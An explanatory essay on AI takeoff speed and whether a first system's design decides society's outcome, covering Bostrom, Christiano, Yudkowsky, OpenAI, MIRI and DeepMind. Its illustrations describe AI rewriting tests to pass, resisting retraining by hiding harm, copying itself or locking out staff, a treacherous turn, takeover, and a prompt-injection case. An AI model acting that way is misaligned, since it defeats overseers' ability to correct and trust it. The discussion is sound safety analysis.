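# Safe AI projects and a safe society: does safety depend on initial design if AI improves very fast?

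## What project safety, societal risk and fast takeoff mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the work deals with one system at a time. A developer builds a model, tests it and tries to make sure it does what the developer wants. Other work deals with a world in which many companies and governments build AI systems and people with very different aims use them. Success at the first kind of work does not guarantee success at the second. Even if a company builds a system without serious faults, another company's system could cause a disaster, or someone could use the first system in a way that causes one.

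How much this gap matters depends partly on speed. Some researchers expect AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that laws, rival developers, public scrutiny and later repairs would all come too late. If they are right, the way one group built the first such system might determine the outcome for everyone. Others expect a longer process, with time to notice mistakes and many developers at a similar level. The terms used in this dispute have changed meaning over the years, so two people who expect the same future may disagree on whether to call it "fast".

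### One project and a whole society

Project-level safety means that one developer's AI system behaves as intended and does not cause serious harm through its own faults. Societal risk is the chance of a society-wide catastrophe from all AI systems and the people who use them. Whether one project is safe does not determine how high societal risk is.

| | Low societal risk | High societal risk |
|---|---|---|
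| Safe project | The system works as intended, rival developers take similar care, and law limits what users can do with it | A safe project works beside a reckless rival, or a well-behaved system helps its owner seize power |
| Unsafe project | A faulty system does damage, and other people, companies or AI systems contain it | A faulty system grows too powerful for anyone to contain |

Suppose one laboratory spends a year testing its system and fixing the problems it finds, while a reckless rival with a similar system skips that work. The careful laboratory has done everything project-level safety requires, but the rival's system is as dangerous as before. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for engineering AI systems with strong safety guarantees, says that solving the technical problems is not enough unless developers everywhere adopt the solutions. *The Singapore Consensus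 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. This concession is more persuasive because both documents argue for more technical research.

If a would-be dictator has a well-behaved AI system, the system's reliability adds to the danger. A coup ordinarily needs many people to go along with it, and some may refuse, whereas software that does exactly what its owner asks will not. That software has still worked perfectly by the narrow standard of the project.

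For the opposite corner of the table, suppose a firm uses an AI agent to manage its payments, and the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts. The bank's monitoring detects the pattern, staff freeze the transfers, and the firm withdraws the agent. The project failed, but society was barely affected. This only works while the people and systems around the faulty agent are strong enough to stop it, a condition that the argument about speed will address.

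Catastrophe could also arise without a reckless rival or a dictator. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post on an interview with the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, reports his comparison with pollution. Nobody wants dirty air, but each driver gets the full benefit of a trip and suffers only a small part of the pollution it causes. Many AI systems could similarly cause harm together, even if each serves its own user well.

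Critch had drawn the underlying distinction with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which separates the safety of present-day systems from "existential safety", meaning avoiding human extinction. They argue that work on the safety of present systems can help with existential safety if the techniques carry over to more powerful AI, but can create a false sense of security if the techniques don't. Societal risk is a broader notion than theirs, because it includes catastrophes that fall well short of extinction. Critch chose to focus on extinction because people argue less about what it is.

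### Alignment, self-improvement and decisive advantage

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. If a programmer asks an AI system to fix a program so that it passes its tests, an aligned system repairs the program. A misaligned system might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, and might do so only when it expects no one to look. The word usually describes one system serving one person or organization. Critch and Krueger call alignment in this sense the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society, and they point out that its meaning becomes less clear when there are many people and many systems. For example, if a group of AI systems obeys its users but makes some of them rich and others poor, it is hard to say whether the group is aligned.

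Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, applies the term only to systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Helping to write code or design experiments does not qualify.

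The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a simple form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets it out, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In symbols, with I for intelligence:

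dI/dt = O / R

If human researchers supply a constant effort O and R is also constant, I rises linearly. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and effort then grows with intelligence. If O = cI and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every (R ln 2)/c units of time. If R falls as well, growth is faster than exponential. But if each improvement makes the next one harder, so that R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear again. Much of the disagreement over takeoff is about R.

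*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of how weak the loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5% of their working time, so they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. The loop matters only if the product does most of its maker's work. Bostrom thought that effort would surge around human level and that recalcitrance would probably fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Superintelligence 6*, which summarises his argument, disagrees with it.

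A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to disempower everyone else, whether or not the holder uses it. A project would have one if, say, its AI could shut down every rival's computers and weapons while protecting its own. Bostrom defined the term more strictly, in terms of "complete world domination", a wording Tom Davidson quotes in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study of how quickly AI might pass human level. According to the report, other things equal, a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, so fewer groups reach the front and one of them is more likely to gain such an advantage.

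### Two ways to measure a takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from the first machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed using economic growth to judge takeoff speed instead. He expected AI's rise to look like a continuous acceleration spread across the world. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. The takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without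 a completed four-year doubling before it.

The word "slow" is misleading here, because Christiano's slow takeoff would change the world economy far faster than anyone now alive has seen. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano calls the takeoff slow because the upheaval starts early enough that people have seen several years of it by the time output doubles in a single year. He expects this because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the very powerful one, and that the slightly worse version would already transform the world.

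Davidson expresses the test as the ratio of one doubling time to the next. A ratio of 4 or more counts as fast, and a ratio of 2 or less counts as slow. If output doubled in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2, and the drop from 8 years to 2 would count as fast. In the historical estimates Davidson used, the five doublings since 1913 all have ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 have ratios between 2 and 3.

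History may contain a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, but only in the distant past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examined estimates of world output and found two candidates. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that coincides with the start of farming, with no earlier doubling on record within 24,000 years. The figures are too sparse to confirm either case.

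The two definitions can classify the same events differently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adopts an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that takeoff at full speed would last 1.5 years. This takeoff runs from an AI that can automate coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "full speed" means that the leading developer divides its computing power as usual and faces no regulation. Bostrom's scale would classify this as a moderate takeoff, but classifying it by Christiano's test would require knowing how the economy had grown beforehand.

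Even in clock time, "fast takeoff" has no settled meaning. Bostrom classes a takeoff of some months as moderate. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, puts many months under "soft" takeoff, while *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, counts a jump of months as "fast". The article argues that a fast takeoff would leave very little time to work out how to control the system, unless someone had done so in advance, though it adds that such a takeoff may turn out to be impossible. This reasoning is more useful than the number of months, and it suggests that the sense of "fast takeoff" relevant to safety is relative, meaning a takeoff too short for most of society to respond while it happens. Eighteen months could qualify, since many major laws take longer than that to draft, pass and bring into force.

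### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

Clock time and economic output give different measures of takeoff speed because they track different things. Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff (how quickly AI systems improve) from impact takeoff (how quickly they change the world). A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but regulation, safety worries or equipment shortages could keep advanced AI out of the economy for decades after it exists.

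Sarma and Bhatt's RAND study divides the path from a new AI capability to its effects on society into stages. The capability first appears, probably inside the company that developed it. Companies later build it into products and working routines, and later still it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI.

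Some of the delay is physical. In Davidson's growth model, if machines, buildings and technology stay fixed, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises output only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace machines and buildings. A laboratory could therefore have AI systems far beyond human ability while national statistics looked ordinary. Davidson treats output as a lagging indicator that may change only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Laboratories' records of how much of their research AI does would show earlier signs, but Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative of these records are proprietary.

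The gap can also close suddenly. Davidson imagines rules that prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system disempowers humanity by force, taking AI's impact from almost nothing to total.

Gopal Sarma drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same distinction in a 2017 note, written before the RAND study. Takeoff speed describes the AI's intelligence and doesn't directly measure visible change in the world. Sarma argued that a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one if the designers got the first systems' values and goals right. This argument is not very reassuring by itself, because it assumes correct design, which is the hardest part of the problem. But it does show that whether speed is harmful depends on other conditions.

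### The claim in dispute

What else has to be true is easiest to see if the claim is written as a conditional with three premises:

1. Capability rises faster than outsiders can respond.
2. Nobody can correct the resulting system afterwards.
3. One project's system determines what happens to everyone.

If all three premises are true, the outcome for society depends on that system's initial design, meaning the goals, training and safeguards it had before it became too powerful to correct. A person can accept this conditional even if they think all three premises are false.

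The argument needs each premise for a different reason. If AI does not improve very fast, institutional checks can act while capability is still rising. These are restraints from outside the system's design, such as law, regulators, auditors, competitors, courts and public pressure. If correction remains possible, a bad design does some harm, perhaps a great deal, before its developer retrains the system or shuts it down. And if no single system determines the outcome, a flawless design is one among many, and its makers are still exposed to the flaws in the others.

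The premises tend to be true together. A short takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely, and nobody could correct a misaligned system that held such an advantage. But none of the premises implies the others. Five laboratories could go through a fast takeoff in the same month without any of them gaining a decisive advantage, and a takeoff lasting thirty years could still end in an arrangement that no one can undo.

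Even if very fast AI improvement makes initial design decisive, project-level safety is not enough to make society safe. Design includes whose orders the system obeys, and a system that faithfully served a would-be dictator would pass every test of project-level safety while still determining the outcome for society. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges of a rapid transition, but others will arrive before it does.

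Some evidence suggests that real disagreements follow these lines. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, without judging whether the premises were sound. They compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun also holds that breakthroughs spread too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. These points roughly match the three premises, though two speakers on one podcast are a small sample.

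The main groups in the dispute disagree about the three premises. Some people accept all three and conclude that designers must get the system right before it becomes powerful. Others reject the premise about correction, arguing that developers put systems into use in steps and apply what they learn from each one's failures to the next. People who worry most about rivalry, misuse and the combined effect of many systems deny that one project's system determines the outcome for everyone. Still others treat the speed premise as partly a matter of choice, since developers and governments could agree to slow down. They look for a mixture of local solutions, which make a particular AI safe, and global ones, which keep any AI on Earth from being dangerous.

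## The view that the first system's design decides the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of all three premises. In 2008 he hoped that one careful group would build a safe system before anyone built an unsafe one, but he now thinks that nobody should build such a system with present methods. His central reason has stayed much the same. He argues that sooner or later someone will run an AI so powerful that nobody could undo a serious mistake in it, and that from then on everyone will depend on what its makers got right beforehand.

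### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit him with the idea that self-improving machines would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

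I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*). But if people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, they have to trust it before they can control it. Its docility then has to come from something other than their control, most obviously from the way they built it.

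Yudkowsky (2008) discussed that condition in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. By "Friendly AI" he means, roughly, an AI whose goals keep it safe and helpful to people even when it is far more capable than them. He sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majority strategy needs most of a large body, such as a parliament or the member states of the United Nations, and can succeed over decades. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent, will and money. Yudkowsky considered local strategies the most practical in general, because raising $100 million is hard but changing world politics is much harder.

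In his account, which strategy would be enough for AI depends on how much damage one system can do and whether safe systems can hold off unsafe ones.

| Situation | Who has to get it right | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy local | One group | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unFriendly ones |
| Majority | Most developers | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and many Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones |
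| Difficult local | One group, before anyone else | The first AI past a key threshold could wipe out humanity if unFriendly, and could protect humanity from later AIs if Friendly |
| Unanimous | Everyone | One AI could wipe out humanity whatever Friendly AIs do, and no AI is powerful enough to stop people building more |

He argued that people cannot choose which situation they are in, any more than they can choose the speed of light. He thought the unanimous case hopeless, because even an unlikely failure eventually happens if it has enough chances. He bet on the difficult local case, and his strategy for it was "The first AI must be Friendly."

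In that case everyone's future depends on the first mind to cross some threshold. He suggested that this might be the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, the capture of a resource that only one AI can hold (such as most of the computers on the Internet), or the acquisition of fast tools for changing the physical world. If one AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and builds molecular machines six hours before it, those six hours might be enough to shut the rival down. Many laboratories now share tools for predicting protein structure, which counts a little against the idea that a leader would keep each breakthrough to itself. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) reports arguing against Yudkowsky that first movers would not quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did.

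Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he wanted a strategy that would do no harm if none came. A design safe enough for a sudden jump should also be safe enough for slow growth, and if AI grew slowly, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly. This argument leaves out the possibility that a group trying to build the first powerful AI may encourage others to race it. One contributor to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* doubts that MIRI's plan to build such a system did much to speed up the race. The contributor treats Yudkowsky's talks and introductions as a separate matter, including his introducing a future DeepMind co-founder to the investor Peter Thiel.

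Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to many more readers. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, divides it into paths, dangers and strategies. The part on dangers combines three claims: the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources without limit. From these, Bostrom concluded that catastrophe is likely unless designers prevent it.

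### How one design could settle everyone's future

Suppose a chemical company puts an AI in charge of production, with the goal of making as much product as possible. The AI's developers also wanted it to avoid poisoning anyone, but their training did not give it that goal.

In time the AI becomes able to design its own replacement. It rates each candidate by how much product it would make. A candidate that also protected the river would make less, so the AI picks one with the goal it already has. Each generation chooses the same way, so the makers' mistake survives while the systems grow more capable. A good goal would survive for the same reason. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if a Friendly AI ever wanted to make itself unFriendly, its Friendliness must already have failed.

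An AI may want a successor with the same goals but lack the skill to build one, so a self-improving AI faces its own version of the alignment problem. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treats keeping a goal stable through repeated self-improvement as something designers have to achieve. He warns that neural networks are poorly suited to this because their users cannot see how they reach decisions. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. An AI might therefore start with acceptable goals and still pass different ones to its successors, so the first design would have to keep the goals stable as well as get them right.

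Now the makers notice the poisoned river and decide to retrain the AI. Retraining would lower output, so the AI's current goal gives it a reason to prevent it. The AI might hide the pollution, copy itself to other computers or lock the staff out of the controls. It could do these things without fearing death or disliking anyone. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern in which very different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The economist Bryan Caplan responded one by one to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, which included this pattern and the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. He agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

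A system can have a reason to resist correction long before it has the power to. Bostrom called the resulting danger a treacherous turn, in which the system behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down, and stops behaving well once they no longer can. If that happens, good behavior in testing is poor evidence of how the system will behave later.

The faster the AI improves, the less time the staff and everyone else have to act. Suppose the company's board, its rivals and the regulators need six months to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and apply it. They have time for six rounds of correction if the AI takes three years to go from human-level ability to overwhelming power, but can't finish even one if it takes two months.

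Yudkowsky uses an analogy from nuclear physics to argue that AI could improve very fast. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements. One initial improvement then leads to about 1,667 in total, which is 1/(1 − 0.9994), and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006 instead, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. A tiny gain in skill could therefore turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing, and an observer would struggle at first to tell them apart. Yudkowsky also calculated that physics permits a brain a million times as fast as a human one. It would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds, and about 19,000 years in a week.

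These numbers show that a runaway process is possible, but not where the threshold lies or whether AI research is near it. A fast mind also has to wait for slow experiments unless it can first build faster tools, which is why Yudkowsky emphasized molecular machines so heavily.

A safe first system does not by itself make the world safe, because the next company's system might be unsafe. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The first safe system would have to do something powerful enough to stop them, which he calls a "pivotal act". His example of the power required is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, though he does not advocate doing it. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak for a task like that. On this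 view, a safe project lowers the risk to society only if it is also strong enough to restrain the other developers.

### One attempt at the dangerous level

In the same 2022 list, Yudkowsky says that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first try where failure would leave nobody able to try again. Some critics took him to mean that people can learn nothing from weaker AI systems, or that superintelligence must arrive overnight. In 2026 he published an essay to distinguish his point from both ideas, and suggested "irretrievability" as a name that would be harder to misread.

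NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. No technician could reach it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. After that the lander could not receive anything, including a repair. Yudkowsky's lesson is that a means of correction can fix only faults that don't disable it. For AI, the corresponding means are retraining and the off switch. If an AI learned to resist these, its developers would lose the tools they needed to remove that resistance. One reader objected that more care on Earth would have prevented the Viking error. That is probably true, but it supports Yudkowsky's argument for getting things right before sending the update.

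Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to show how a new project can fail despite experience and testing. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but even spinning the probe in a centrifuge and testing it in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand what happens inside their systems far less well than NASA understood spacecraft.

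His third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to take at least three days to get through it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 German forces got through quickly, and France fell. The French could see the invasion arrive one battalion after another, but it was too late to build the line differently. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue against taking comfort in gradual progress, since a disaster can unfold in small steps and still leave no time to rebuild the defences.

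Several readers disputed this history of the Maginot Line. They noted that the line did much of what its planners intended by pushing the attack elsewhere, and that French war games had suggested that an army might come through the Ardennes. These corrections move the blame from the fortifications to the high command, and they show that an organization can have the right warning and ignore it. They don't support relying on learning from failure, since France still got no second attempt.

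This view does not require AI to become superhuman in a day. In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky compared developers to a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, at some point it can burn the city down, and what its keepers learned while it was young and harmless has to hold once it is grown. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) found some of the older chapter's claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but judged that its argument only required an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed.

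If Yudkowsky is right, developers still face the critical try when AI improves slowly. But they have more harmless systems to study beforehand, and outsiders have longer to stop a project that looks unready. A fast takeoff would remove both advantages, and more would depend on a design that fewer people had checked.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn useful things from weaker systems, but he doubts that they can learn enough. In the exchange about dragons, he imagined 24 differences between AI systems whose failures people can survive and systems whose failures would kill them. Developers notice 12 of the differences in weaker systems and foresee another 6, which leaves 6 surprises. If they had an 80% chance of coming through each surprise safely, and the chances were independent, they would come through all six about 26% of the time. The 80% is made up, like his 24 differences,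 but the calculation shows how much depends on the number of surprises. Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accept that there is a first critical try, but are more hopeful about what people can learn before it.

### What a second attempt is worth

Suppose engineers get a new kind of design wrong half the time. If a failure costs them only money, they can try again. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so they end up with a working design about 99.9% of the time. If the first failure is final, they succeed only 50% of the time. To do as well with one attempt as with ten, they would have to cut their failure rate from 50% to about 0.1%.

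Real attempts are rarely independent. If all ten designs rest on the same mistaken assumption, all ten may fail. If the engineers learn from each failure, they may need only three or four attempts. Learning can also help when only one attempt is critical. If the engineers learned enough from nine harmless prototypes to cut the failure rate of a tenth, irreversible design to 5%, they would still get only one critical try, but the odds would be 19 to 1 in their favour. So one can believe that humanity gets one attempt and also that practice helps. The useful disagreement is over how far practice lowers the failure rate, whether to 40%, 5% or 0.1%.

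Passing one critical try may not end the danger. A reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that each more powerful system could be a critical try of its own. At a 1% risk each time, a hundred such systems would leave only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Over an unlimited series, the risk per system would have to keep shrinking quickly for people to have any lasting chance. So the first system's design settles the outcome only if that system, or whoever controls it, then prevents or supervises all later attempts; otherwise, the later designs have to be right too.

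Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should make the attempt yet. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to create a contagious virus that reverses ageing. A good engineer would refuse, because nobody understands ageing well enough to propose a design that ought to work. He thinks people understand the inside of a language model much less well than they understand ageing. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, from an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to the race between developers. It says that the winner's intentions make no difference, because an AI's preferences are not "sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". In 2008 much the same premises had led Yudkowsky to want a Friendly AI built first. The main change since then is in his estimate of anyone's chance of getting the design right.

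### When speed would help

Sarma argued in a 2017 note that if the design were right, a fast takeoff might even be safer than a slow one, because a system that understood far more than any person would also act with more information, insight and skill. For example, a well-designed AI reorganising a country's electricity grid at roughly human level would make human mistakes, some of which would cause blackouts, but an AI far above that level would foresee most of them. On this reasoning, a slow takeoff would keep society for longer in the stage where AI systems are powerful enough to disrupt things but not yet skilled enough to avoid doing so.

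Sarma grants that if the design is flawed, a slow takeoff may give people opportunities to step in. The choice between fast and slow therefore depends on how likely the design is to be flawed. Suppose that, with a good design, a slow takeoff causes 1 unit of harm and a fast one causes none. With a flawed design, a slow takeoff causes 100 units and a fast one causes 1,000. The fast takeoff then has lower expected harm only if the chance of a flawed design is below about 1 in 900. Other numbers would give another threshold, but whenever a flawed fast takeoff would be far worse than a flawed slow one, Sarma's argument holds only if we can be very confident in the design.

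A correct design might also arrive too early for society. Forethought argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. If a well-designed system came quickly, that work would be unfinished. Sarma himself mentions a limit on what alignment can do. Two people who each want an apple may quarrel if there is only one, and an AI that respected everybody's values would still have to decide, or let someone decide, who gets it.

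### Costly failure and likely failure

A failure that cannot be undone is very harmful, but that alone does not make it likely. A skydiver whose main parachute has failed gets one attempt with the reserve, which usually opens because manufacturers have tested the same design many times in much the same conditions. Expecting disaster from AI requires some reason to think that the first dangerous system will be more like Mars Observer than like a reserve parachute.

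One critic pressed this point in the exchange about dragons. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, though nobody has tested it there, so pointing to a change of conditions means little until someone explains which change matters and why. Yudkowsky answers that lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worth it. An AI cleverer than its testers might similarly work out that it is no longer being tested, which a machine shipped to Australia cannot do. This is a good reason to distrust tests on an AI that already has hidden aims, but a much weaker reason to expect an AI to have them.

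Another reader distinguished between kinds of alignment failure. People will probably survive to correct an AI that cheats on its tasks or behaves erratically, but they may get no chance to correct one that secretly seeks power. If there is a 50% chance that alignment fails in some way, and one failure in five is of the power-seeking kind, the chance of an irretrievable failure is 10%. That would still be an appalling risk to take with everyone's lives, but it is far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky expects.

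Readers also used his Maginot Line example to argue against him. Both sides in a war get only one attempt, as France and Germany did, yet one of them wins. Two evenly matched armies each have about a 50% chance of winning, so having only one attempt cannot by itself make failure nearly certain. An AI that tried to seize control might also get only one attempt, if people would shut it down after it failed.

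Yudkowsky could accept all this about wars and still deny that the sides are evenly matched. A superintelligence working against its developers would be the stronger side by definition, and the developers would have to achieve something they understand poorly. One of the readers who raised the war objection conceded that a failed takeover might not protect people for long. If more attempts followed, humanity would have to defeat every one. If ten attempts each had a 10% chance of success, humanity would survive all ten about 35% of the time.

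This reply is strong, but it depends on how wide the gap in ability would be and how little developers would understand their systems. Yudkowsky himself lists novelty, speed and narrow safety margins as difficulties separate from irretrievability. Someone can accept everything he says about single attempts and still expect this one to succeed, if they think AI systems of roughly human ability will exist for several years first and help developers check their successors.

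## The view that safety is learned from one system to the next

If AI systems of roughly human ability are around for several years, developers have time to find out how each one fails and to build the next one better. Each design then has to keep a system safe only until its successor replaces it, so much less depends on the first design. People who take this view mostly accept that a mistake could one day be irreversible, but they expect the design in use by then to come out of long practice on weaker systems.

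### OpenAI's change of method

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive at a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would be followed by one that could change the world. It now thinks of the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

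Its safety method follows from that forecast. If safety depends on a single moment, developers can only rehearse for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back for fear of malicious use. If AI instead advances through a series of systems, the current system is the best guide to the next one, and developers learn less by keeping it in the laboratory. OpenAI therefore practises iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps so that it can apply lessons from each one's failures to the next. It also hopes that gradual release will give society time to adapt.

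Suppose a company releases an assistant that can read and send email. Within a week, users discover that instructions hidden in a web page can make it forward private messages. The company fixes the fault and tests its next assistant, which can also make payments, for the same weakness. If the first assistant had been able to make payments too, the first people to discover the fault might have lost their savings.

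People can judge the same release reckless or prudent depending on how they expect AI to progress. OpenAI recalls that people in the field who expected a sudden leap to AGI thought releasing ChatGPT harmed safety, while those who expected a series of steps thought it was a chance to learn.

OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a system became too risky to release, the company might test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the system had developed. It could keep learning under those conditions, but a few hundred trusted users will find fewer faults than millions of ordinary ones, so it would learn more slowly and have the least information about the systems it most needs to understand.

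### MIRI's reply

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* belongs to a series in which each author speaks only for themselves. The response first objects to the word "continuous". In AI forecasting, progress is continuous if each new observation fits the trend in the earlier data, so continuous progress can still be extremely steep. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and being able to predict such an upheaval would not make it manageable.

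The paper then interprets OpenAI as predicting centuries of change within a few years. This slightly overstates OpenAI's claim, which is only that the transformation will start within a few years. But OpenAI never says how much time it expects between one system and the next, and a method that relies on learning from each system needs an estimate of this.

The second objection is about uncertainty. OpenAI argues that nobody can foresee every problem from theory, so developers have to learn by testing real systems. The author replies that if an experiment has a decent chance of killing everyone, scientists can decide not to run it. The author also compares OpenAI's language with a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which stressed how much scientists still did not know. The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies were casting doubt on evidence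 of harm, while OpenAI lists the possible harms itself. But it fits in one respect, because in all three cases the company that profits from continuing also decides how much uncertainty is acceptable.

The most serious objection is to OpenAI's hope that AI will help to align superintelligence, which the company admits is "not yet proven". In 2023 OpenAI said that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It hopes AI will become good enough at alignment research before it can cause a global catastrophe. MIRI's author points out that nobody knows where either threshold lies, how far apart they are, or whether they differ at all. If AI reaches the dangerous one first, the plan kills everyone. The author thinks that before OpenAI builds such a system, it should have to show that this won't happen.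 OpenAI's best answer is that researchers may have to study more capable systems to locate either threshold, but that is no reason to hurry.

### Smooth progress in a short time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs (computing power, data and research effort) grow gradually. If a chatbot turned in one step into a system that could replace all human labor, they would expect to have missed some major problem. If the steps are smaller, they can test each safety method on current systems, plan for the next few increases in scale and leave more distant dangers until they know more about them.

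The assumption, as Shah and colleagues describe it, allows for sudden improvements if they are rare, if each affects only a narrow skill, and if none takes a model straight from failing at a task to doing it reliably. For example, a model might suddenly become excellent at finding flaws in software. If it were still poor at planning, it could not carry out a long attack on its own, and the developer would have time to strengthen its defenses.

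Part of the evidence comes from other technologies. When thousands of people work on something, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves another part as the bottleneck, so the whole improves more smoothly than its parts. A historical search by Grace and colleagues found several inventions that each brought a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but these were uncommon. AI has also been fairly predictable on broad tests. One study that Shah and colleagues cite forecast models' overall scores from the results of models trained with a tenth of the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power and predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point.

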